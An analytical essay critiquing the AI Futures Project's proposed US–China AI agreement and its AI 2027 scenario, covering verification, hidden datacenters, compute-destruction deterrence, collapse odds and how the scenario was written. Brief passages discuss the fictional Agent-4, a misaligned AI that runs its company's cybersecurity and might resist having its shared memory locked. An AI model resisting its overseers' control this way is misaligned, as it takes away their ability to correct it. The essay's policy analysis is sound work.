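Money is therefore a minor obstacle, but time may be a larger one. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project itself judges that core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. Yet the scenario goes from prototypes to near-total accounting in about three years. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes one such prototype, which the company is building on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The device records the data entering and leaving the rack, so that an inspector can repeat some of the work elsewhere and check the results against what the operator declared.

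The plan also requires companies to publish logs of the work in their research datacenters on a public website as it happens. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits from government auditors, because a company could do as it liked between visits. Auditors might also mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. Rival companies would be harder to fool and would have strong reason to complain. Companies could keep customer conversations and model weights private.

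Friedman doubts that China could comply with a deal even if it wanted to. He argues that its government is good at financing infrastructure and directing companies but poorly suited to independent audits, honest disclosure of military-linked work, or outside limits on the Party. American inspectors would be asking Chinese officials for things they don't give their own citizens.

The two governments might also agree to drop the parts of the plan that protect other people. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the monitoring would give governments physical access to nearly all use of AI. The plan lets companies serve customers without keeping records, but only on the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, compared with up to 100 billion for services that keep records. A commenter asked why China would sign this version rather than one with no privacy. Kokotajlo replied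 that surveillance would be worse under nearly every alternative, and that the plan would still work with much more private use. His reply may give citizens a good reason to prefer the plan, but it doesn't give either government a reason to keep the privacy rules.

### A secret project under a dam

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, China cheats from the beginning. The Party hides a datacenter beneath a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. The datacenter has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. According to a reply on the authors' behalf in the comments on Mowshowitz's post, such a project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal, even if China prepared competently. The reply estimates about a 10 percent chance that the project would secretly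 build AI better than top human experts before 2040.

Davidson reports that the AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion to go about five times as fast with ten times as much compute. With a thirtieth of the compute, the explosion should then take about 11 times as long, since 5 raised to the power log₁₀ 30 is about 10.8. If a leading lab could have completed it in a year, the project under the dam would need almost 11 years. Alexander also says that a hidden project would need more than a decade.

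But the people in the covert project under the dam could read everything that the open labs published. If those papers let them do as much with one chip as a leading lab could do with three before the deal, their disadvantage would fall from a factor of 30 to a factor of 10, and the intelligence explosion would take five years instead of 11. The plan tries to prevent this by restricting new algorithms and improving AI mainly through more compute, which spies can't copy. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the plan's own follow-up, lists covert projects among the subjects that need more research.

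Kokotajlo has a more general answer to people who fear small secret projects. He argues that if 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the giant datacenters that companies already run could do it in months, so the world would be even more dangerous without a deal. He is right that anyone who fears the hidden project should also fear the open ones. His argument makes a deal more desirable, but it doesn't make the deal easier to enforce.

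A sufficiently efficient algorithm would defeat the plan. Alexander accepts that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, no agreement can work without trust, because anyone could hide a few machines. He thinks this is decades away. The reply under Mowshowitz's post adds that people have long tried to build AI that learns as efficiently as a brain, without success. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post considered what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both learned of such an algorithm. Each could run it in secret, so the deal would last only if each feared its own AI enough to hold back, knowing that the other might not.

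### Datacenters as hostages

Kokotajlo worries that a deal could make a later race worse. If the US was a year from superintelligence in 2029 and the agreement collapsed in 2033, the US would have far more compute than before and might be only a month away. He wants mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), under which the chips that the two countries built after signing would be destroyed if the agreement collapsed, returning both roughly to where they started.

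He describes two ways to arrange this and would use both. American chips could need a regular code from China to keep running, and Chinese chips a code from America. In case either government suspected a flaw in that system, America would build its new datacenters in Mongolia, where Chinese troops could quickly seize them, and China would build its own in Canada. The staff would presumably wreck the chips before the soldiers reached them. This is meant to avoid a missile strike on Virginia, which could easily start a war.

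Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land rather than countries with interests. When Luisa Rodriguez, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, said she might protest if she were Canadian, Kokotajlo answered that another country could take Canada's place, and that host countries could ask for money, access to what the datacenters were doing, or a share of them. Designing the system for more than two powers may be harder than finding a willing host. Davidson asks where Europe would put its datacenters once it caught up. If China could reach them and America couldn't, America would have to trust China to stop a European breakout, and China and Europe might attempt one together.

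Davidson thinks the larger danger is what he calls dry tinder, the compute and unused algorithms that would build up under the deal. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the rules limit software progress. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year without the added compute would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Companies would also have published but forbidden algorithms that a cheat could use immediately.

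These figures are probably too dramatic. In the comments on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, one reader objected that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take a fixed amount of time however many chips a lab has. If such steps make up only 5 percent of the year, or 18 days, the explosion would take about 32 days in 2033 and 19 in 2040. That would leave a few weeks to respond instead of a few hours, but it is still much faster than the year-long explosion that frightened everyone into signing.

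Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat to destroy a cheat's datacenters, even if it caught the cheat in time. Under nuclear deterrence, America doesn't attack Russia because Russia would retaliate. Under MACD, if America cheated, China might leave its datacenters alone for the same reason, so fear of retaliation would protect the cheat. Striking would also leave China further behind, because the two countries would fall back on older chips kept in storage, which neither can destroy and which are split in the same ratio as their compute before the deal. By 2040 America would have a little under twice as much compute as China if neither struck, and ten times as much if both did.

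A country that cheated but kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so the plan exposes those to attack as well as the chips. By the late 2030s, they make up most of the physical economy. In the inequality for preventive strikes, a strike was worthwhile if qpL, the expected loss it would avert, was greater than W, the loss it would bring on the attacker. With the earlier figures of 0.5 for q, 0.6 for p and 100 for L, China could accept a loss of up to 30. Losing its new datacenters might put W at 15 in 2031, and losing most of its industry might put it at 60 in 2038. Even if a faster explosion raised p to 0.9, the limit would rise only to 45. The threat is therefore believable in the early years but becomes less believable as the economy comes to depend on AI.

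The threat of a Chinese strike could deter America from cheating even if America isn't certain that China would carry it out. Suppose America gains 30 from a breach if China does nothing and loses 60 if China strikes. America should then expect to lose by cheating if the chance of a strike is above one in three. If it expects a decisive strategic advantage worth 240 instead, the chance has to be above four in five. MACD could therefore discourage ordinary violations quite well but fail to stop a bid for decisive strategic advantage, which is the violation it exists to prevent.

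Kokotajlo wants pressing the button to hurt the country that presses it, so that it is close to a last resort. If a government could destroy a rival's compute with little loss to itself, he says, it might threaten to do so over a tariff. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the concern that a country whose economy depended less on chips than its rival's could still gain by destroying both sides' compute, even if nobody had cheated. Increasing the harm to the country that presses the button discourages this kind of abuse but also makes the punishment for real cheating less credible, so the plan has to strike a balance and maintain it while the economy is doubling every year.

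Davidson suggests two changes. Governments could let highly reliable AI systems order the destruction, so that no leader could back out. Or they could freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly, which would leave less room for sudden progress if the deal failed. He leans toward the second, at least at first, because a country can add chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy them. *Suggestions For Further Work* agrees that limiting compute might be easier to enforce. However, a secret project under a dam could steal the improved software.

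### Deciding whether someone has cheated

In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this sort of confrontation. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, can take a dispute to a panel instead of settling it by strength alone. Plan A details how each country could wreck the other's economy but includes no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. Officials in either capital would hesitate to sign on those terms. The essay suggests that Plan A lacks such a procedure because any tiebreaker acceptable to one side would be unacceptable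 to the other.

Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to include, and that he would gladly adopt a better design if someone proposed one. Even without one, he thinks governments that can see each other's research will bargain better than governments that can't. The trade example also supports him more than the essay suggests. Since 2019 the World Trade Organization has had no working appeals body, because the US blocked the appointment of new judges. A formal court doesn't bind a great power that no longer wants it. The nuclear treaties used more modest bodies, such as New START's standing commission, where American and Russian officials discussed complaints and neither side could outvote the other. Plan A could easily add a similar commission, which would at least give the two presidents something to try before a dispute escalated.

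Agreeing on what should count as an alarm is harder for an intelligence explosion than for a missile launch. Radar and satellites can detect a launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other can see its missiles. The essay asks readers to imagine that the only sign of a launch was a panel of quarrelsome experts deciding that one had probably happened. The evidence of an intelligence explosion could be that uncertain, especially in the first days.

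False alarms would be a problem even with good monitoring. Suppose a serious breach happens in 1 percent of years, and inspectors detect 95 percent of breaches. In 2 percent of the other years, something harmless looks just as alarming. The chance that an alarm is real is then

0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198) ≈ 32 percent.

A leader who dismissed every alarm as false would be right two times out of three. A machine programmed to bomb whenever the alarm went off, which Davidson suggests, would usually destroy two economies because of a false alarm. The figures are invented, but real breaches should be rare if the deal is working, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of alarms that will be false.

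Officials can ignore a warning for bad reasons. In several of the failures that the AI Futures Project imagines, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or leaders approve an unsafe AI because they want it to succeed. MACD can remove the incentive to cheat deliberately, but it doesn't stop people from reading unclear evidence in whatever way suits them.

Transparency helps counter wishful thinking about safety when the two countries want different things. American officials may talk themselves into trusting an American company, but Chinese experts can read the same logs and have strong reason to be suspicious. Roughly this happens in the scenario in 2031, with the roles reversed. Transparency helps much less when both governments benefit from the same mistake. The scenario has the economy growing by about 85 percent a year in the early 2030s, and if a new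 training method promised to sustain that growth, neither president would want to hear that it was dangerous. Independent researchers could still object in public, but they couldn't stop the training because they don't control the chips.

### The odds of collapse

Friedman reports that the plan's writers individually gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Timewell, which checked its figures against the text and supplements in October, gives the same range. The 80,000 Hours summary put the writers' estimate at 5 to 20 percent by the end of July. Lawfare says Kokotajlo had already changed his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

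Friedman also quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that the agreement, if it happened, would have about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The reply under Mowshowitz's post gives a similar figure, about 50 percent by 2040. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly rate h satisfies

(1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.52,

so h is about 6.3 percent. Over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, the same rate gives a 51 percent chance of failure, so the two figures agree. Combining 48 percent with the newer range for adoption gives roughly a 3 to 10 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it in good shape for a decade.

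A yearly risk of 6.3 percent is not obviously too high or too low. Alexander mentions two precedents. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the last of them expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before America left. Plan A requires far more than either. The START treaties let inspectors count warheads but didn't require Russia to publish its research or build its missiles where American soldiers could seize them.

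The risk that a deal fails probably won't stay constant. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, argues that enforcement would be weakest at the start, and that the deal would become more stable once reliable lie detectors existed, because officials who refused a test would need an excuse. If the chance of failure were 10 percent a year for the first four years, a rate of only 3.8 percent a year for the next six would produce the same 48 percent chance of failure over the ten years. About a third of such deals would fail by 2033, compared with 23 percent at a constant rate. Early failures are less frightening for anyone worried about chip stockpiles, because the countries would have had less time to build them up.

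The deal could still be worth making despite a 48 percent chance of failure. If it ends in 2035 and each side destroys the other's new compute, the world has gained six years of safety research and is otherwise roughly back where it was. If neither side does, the race resumes with far more compute than it had in 2029. If the threat works half the time, up to 24 percent of deals would end within ten years in a faster race than the one they replaced. Kokotajlo thinks the original race would probably end in disaster anyway, so he can accept that risk. Davidson argues that someone who puts the risk of extinction without a deal at only 10 percent, and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion, should worry that Plan A would create a new danger.

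### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Trump and Xi talked about AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). On 20 September, a few days before Xi visited Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing hadn't yet said whether it would accept the proposal.

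The US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for incidents. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence, and the Chinese call it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. China's account of the summit, described in Stan's *Always under human control* (2026), also mentions working together to prevent the misuse of AI. However, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the meeting ended without a formal agreement on AI.

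The United States and China had made a firmer promise about AI before. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement.

The 2026 talks count against the bleakest reading of *AI 2027*, in which a country that is winning sees no point in negotiating. America was ahead in September, yet it made the proposal. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that it did so while President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, so a scenario writer who relied on his speeches would have missed the offer. An incident channel could also prevent some of the false alarms that make MACD so dangerous.

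But neither government gave up anything it wanted. A government gives up little by warning the other about an accident, and the other cannot check what the warning leaves out. Neither country has declared its chips or let a foreign inspector into a datacenter. The September talks also avoided export controls, which affect how much compute China can have, and Friedman expects any larger bargain to fail over them. Even he thinks hotlines, notifications and limited visits to civilian datacenters would be worthwhile as the first steps of a much slower process than Plan A.

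Cold War arms control moved more slowly than the deal in *AI 2040*. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests the same summer. They didn't sign a nuclear arms treaty with extensive on-site inspections until 1987. *AI 2040* allows three years between the incident channel and a deal that opens nearly every large datacenter in each country to the other's inspectors.

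## How the method of writing a scenario distorts its actors

Many of the choices that critics dispute, from China's patience to Agent-4's surrender, may come from how Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027*. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each later period until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 of their tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

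The evidence behind the story gets weaker as it goes along. For 2025 and 2026, when officials do little, the writers mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 the speedup that AI gives to AI research starts to have major effects, and the writers say their predictions from then on are much less grounded. Presidents and party leaders also start making the decisions that matter in 2027, and the writers had mostly judgment and games to base those decisions on.

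### What the likeliest story leaves out

Soon after publication, a reader called Yitzi wrote *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, an alternative version in which a stock market crash, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in late 2026 and public protests together delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that this could happen. They explained that if a crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each had a 30 percent chance, the scenario would include none of them because each would probably not happen, even though at least one of them probably would.

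If the three shocks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 percent.

If each of the three shocks has a 30 percent chance and they are independent, the story with no shocks has a 34 percent chance. That makes it the most likely single story, since a crash alone has a chance of about 15 percent and all three shocks together have less than 3 percent. A writer who wants the most likely story is therefore right to leave out all three shocks, but will still be wrong about two times in three. Assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one shock, because a war over Taiwan would probably crash the market too. If the shocks always came together, that chance would fall from 66 percent to 30 percent.

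The same arithmetic can make an actor look passive. Suppose the General Secretary has a 5 percent chance each month of doing something drastic. A writer who picks the most likely action each month will have him do nothing every time. But over the 18 months from mid-2026 to the end of 2027, the chance that he does something drastic at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 percent. A critic who says China would have acted eventually therefore doesn't have to identify the month.

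The AI Futures Project reports that its tabletop exercises always include cyberattacks, that players sometimes invade Taiwan, and that a few games escalate to a third world war. *AI 2027* includes cyberattacks but no invasion or world war, as one would expect from writers who leave out events that occur in only a minority of games. According to Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027*, one of the writers called the scenario "a conservative position where the trends don't change, nobody does an insane thing". The reviewer was unconvinced and thought it read like a backward rationalization of how a singularity could happen.

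A writer who chooses the most likely event at each step can miss the most likely story. Suppose a President has a 60 percent chance of refusing a treaty and a 40 percent chance of signing it. If he refuses, four outcomes are equally likely, so each of those stories has a chance of 0.6 × 0.25 = 15 percent. If he signs, one outcome is 90 percent likely, so that story has a chance of 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 percent. A writer working step by step will have him refuse, and produce a story less than half as likely as the 36 percent one. Rewriting the whole draft helps only if the writer also follows the branches that looked less likely at first.

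In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He compares this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by imagining that every step goes to plan. He doesn't think adding a few shocks would fix the problem, because any particular shock is unlikely. He also expects surprises to slow AI down more than they speed it up, which is why the single most likely date for powerful AI is earlier than the median date.

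Other organizations write several stories instead of one. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties in different ways to produce five scenarios. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also has five, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Such a set can show a government responding in more than one way, but five different stories are hard to prove wrong. The British scenarios also deliberately leave out any policy intervention by the British government, so that officials can use them to test policies.

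### Habits that could mislead an author

Leaving out unlikely events can't explain every doubtful choice. Authors' habits of thought may also distort their characters, but any claim about such a habit is only a hypothesis. A long scenario will contain a passage to support almost any such claim, so each needs checking against passages that contradict it.

Authors may treat a state or a company as a single mind once it has made a decision. People in the story argue beforehand, as when hawks and doves in Beijing disagree about what to do and the American committee splits 6–4, but afterward nearly everyone except the whistleblower goes along. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", the General Secretary "finally commits fully" to AI, and the country reorganizes its research around his decision. Harms distrusts stories in which somebody wakes up, because he thinks societies usually change their views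 gradually. He thinks even ChatGPT convinced most people only that AI was probably important.

Real officials often keep fighting decisions they oppose. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in March 2026, Rep. Sam Liccardo of California proposed amending the Defense Production Act to forbid retaliation against developers that put safeguards on their technology. He forced a committee vote on the amendment, according to his office's press release, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon's Misguided AI Posture* (2026). In *AI 2027*, the President uses the same law against five companies, and nobody in Congress tries to take that power away.

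Scenario writers may also expect other people to come to share their beliefs. In August 2027 "the reality of the intelligence explosion hits the White House", and China reaches many of the same conclusions. Both governments now roughly agree with Kokotajlo and colleagues about how much a small lead in AI is worth, but they don't come to share the writers' fear of AI itself. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders easily persuade themselves that they have fixed Agent-4, and the American government trusts Agent-4's successor with weapons. Harms expects powerful people to disagree with the writers about the stakes of the race too. He predicts that the President still won't really understand the situation in May 2027, however well informed he is, and that Xi will mostly be trying to keep pace.

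Fast progress can also become an excuse for an actor's inaction. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander concludes that if progress is this fast, there won't be time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation, so a great deal will depend on people inside the companies. This reasoning is convenient for an author because it can explain why almost any actor did nothing. Yet officials in the same scenario act quite fast when they want to. Most OpenBrain employees get security clearances within about two months, and the White House sets up the Oversight Committee in the same month as the leak. The date of the intelligence explosion isn't enough to show that an actor ran out of time, because that also depends on how long the action takes and when the actor first had a reason to start.

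The story also follows only two countries and one company. America's allies are "out of the loop" in May 2027, and Russia appears mainly in a failed attempt at theft. Many of these other countries demand a pause in October, but they only react to what the main actors have done.

Harms made a similar complaint about combining the leading American labs into OpenBrain. Under the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that "in our wargames we don't lump them all together". He added that the race had turned out closer than he had realized. He still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess, because he expected one company to regain a lead of a couple of months within a few years. Turning the wargames into a story therefore removed some of the competition between companies that the writers had seen in them.

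The slowdown ending is the clearest case of a plot deciding what an actor does. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that it was harder to write than the race ending because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. Wei Dai, a reader, asked why Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock its shared memory without fighting back, when it runs the company's cybersecurity and could see the decision coming. Kokotajlo answered that he had thought of this objection before publication but kept the story unchanged because there were a few ways it could make sense. Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at corporate politics, or the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. The writers accepted a merely possible event here, although elsewhere they asked what was most likely to happen.

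AI 2027 says that its race ending was written without aiming for any particular outcome, and that its authors hope it doesn't come true. The President may refuse China's offer simply because they thought he would. But they had already finished a complete draft before starting the published version, so they had some idea where the story was going.

### Is the world in equilibrium?

Six months after publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project released *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which asks anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. It warns that many plans depend on an unstated assumption that someone, "for no apparent reason", won't follow their incentives. To find these assumptions, it recommends repeatedly asking "Is the world in equilibrium?" In an equilibrium, every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests,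 given its constraints and what the others are doing.

Norland, the country about to lose its river, fails this test if it protests when it could launch a raid worth 30. If the neighbor would respond by bombing a port, the raid is worth −10, and Norland passes by protesting. Authors can therefore use the test to raise incentive objections to their own work before a critic does.

The AI Futures Project borrows an example from the writer Gwern, who asked what America would do after beating China to AGI by a year. It could hack Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology or just enjoy the economic growth. A plan that consists only of "win the race" doesn't specify which. The group also found a gap in its own plan, in which the US and China agreed to pause before either built a superhuman coder. A robust agreement would need ways to check compliance, and much of the technology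 for that didn't exist, so the group added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it.

That repair was about what governments could do more than what they wanted. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post argued that every scenario makes unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them and who will comply without being forced. An author who asks only about incentives could easily miss a President who wants a pause but has no legal power to order one. The definition of equilibrium mentions constraints, so it covers this case, but only if the author knows what the constraints are.

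Even a careful author can't always choose between very different stories by checking whether any actor would gain by changing course alone. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, neither country would gain by doing so, whether both are holding back or both are racing. A story about a lasting treaty and a story about a race to the end therefore both pass the test. Which one happens depends on trust, which the payoffs don't determine.

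Another commenter made a more basic objection, that the test "goes out the window with people like Trump". The commenter cited tariffs and incoherent export controls, and imagined Xi insulting Trump about AI on national television, which might change America's policy without changing its interests. The AI Futures Project answered that it wasn't claiming the world is in equilibrium. If a plan works only when a major actor behaves against its incentives, that counts against the plan but isn't necessarily fatal, because its author might have a good argument that the President will be irrational in the way the plan requires.

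This defense is reasonable when the test is used to check plans, but it works less well for forecasts, because real leaders make mistakes. Suppose a true account of the next few years includes ten major decisions, and leaders follow their interests nine times out of ten. The chance that they do so all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so a strict test would reject the true account about two times in three. A scenario writer applying the test in 1940 might have cut a scene in which Hitler declares war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor, since his treaty with Japan didn't require him to.

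An outsider can also mistake an unfamiliar motive for no motive. Trump's export policy looks incoherent if he is trying to preserve a lead in AI, but less so if he wants revenue and a trade deal. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project accepts that actors may fail to serve their own interests because of ignorance, poor coordination or options they never considered, and asks only that the author give the reason. Under that milder rule, Hitler's declaration could stay in the story if the author explained it, but the author would still need to explain why the General Secretary doesn't threaten to blockade Taiwan to get a pause.

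The post admits that writing a scenario can mislead its author. People tend to think an event is more likely if they can easily picture it, an effect called the simulation heuristic, and writing *AI 2027* required picturing that year in unusual detail. Filling in details can also make an author more confident without clearing up their confusion about the parts the story skips. Asking about equilibrium helps with choices the author has noticed, but someone else may have to point out the rest.

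### How the predictions have scored

If step-by-step stories predict trends better than decisions, their technical predictions should be more accurate than their political ones. The record so far fits that pattern, but most of the political predictions are for dates that haven't arrived yet, and the people and AI systems who graded the scenarios' predictions were not always independent.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion they had predicted. They had expected a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems, but the best model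 scored 74.5 percent. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that agents would be impressive but unreliable.

The quantities they highlight are test scores, revenue, company valuations, compute and how much AI speeds up research. None is a government's decision. The omission is fair, because officials do almost nothing in the story's chapters for 2025. The first major political prediction, that China would begin nationalizing its AI research in mid-2026, looks wrong so far.

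A slower pace also changes what the actors have time to do. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65 percent of the predicted speed, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting into 2027. At 75 percent, the same calculation gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028, about 16 months. When they used the original 65 percent and also allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, their model gave two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. At that pace, the eight months between the theft of Agent-2 and the committee's vote would become 16.

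*Situational Awareness* makes more political forecasts that can be checked. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by Philipp Dubach, finds that the essay's forecasts about computing and energy mostly held up. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the American buildout and natural gas to supply much of it, and he foresaw models that reason at length before answering. But the labs haven't merged, Congress hasn't appropriated trillions, no coalition of democracies has formed and export controls have loosened. Dubach argues that a story with dates suits processes that follow steady trends but handles elections, changes of leadership and coalitions badly. Aschenbrenner told an interviewer that he often tries "to tell the modal story" because it is concrete.

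In May 2026, the first version of *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counted eight technical predictions as confirmed and eight others, including the political ones, as false. The August version drops that count and calls the political verdict provisional, since some deadlines run to 2028 or the end of the decade. The misses are closely related, because a merger, huge appropriations and tighter export controls would all follow if Washington decided that AGI was a national emergency. Aschenbrenner may therefore have been marked down several times for one mistake about Washington, or for being early once. Eight independent misses would be damning, since someone guessing by coin toss would get all eight wrong only 0.4 percent of the time.

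Scoring also favors technical forecasts, because they can be partly right. A forecast of compute growth can earn partial credit if compute grows at 65 percent of the predicted rate, but a forecast that labs will merge is either right or wrong. Political predictions can still succeed. In an earlier scenario, written in 2021, Kokotajlo predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

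Two other reviews of Aschenbrenner's essay relied heavily on AI. For *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), Anthropic's Claude did the substantive analysis, and Google's Gemini criticized it in two rounds. The review found that infrastructure investment had run ahead of Aschenbrenner's predictions and that the government's response had lagged behind them. It also judged most of his specific claims about competition with China to be correct, including those about espionage and the Party "waking up". A commenter objected that he saw no sign of the arms race on which the essay depends. Harris agreed that the review had given the arms race too little attention and added a section on it.

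*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The three on track concern model abilities, compute growth and investment. The forecast of a government project is still open. Its author concedes that a scorecard favors concrete, quantitative claims over strategic ones that may matter more, and said that AI had probably written more than 30 percent of the post.

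The one prediction marked wrong is that open-source AI would fade. This was a misjudgment of incentives as well as a technical miss. Chinese companies made real advances in designing models and then chose to give the results away, which Aschenbrenner hadn't expected anyone near the frontier to keep doing.

Kokotajlo and colleagues announced a bet with Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, who bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and wins $100 if he is right, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89 percent sure. Outside judges, chosen from a list that includes Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the top three AI models of the day, will decide in April 2028. By then, the dates *AI 2027* gives for the theft, the leak and the committee's vote will all have passed.
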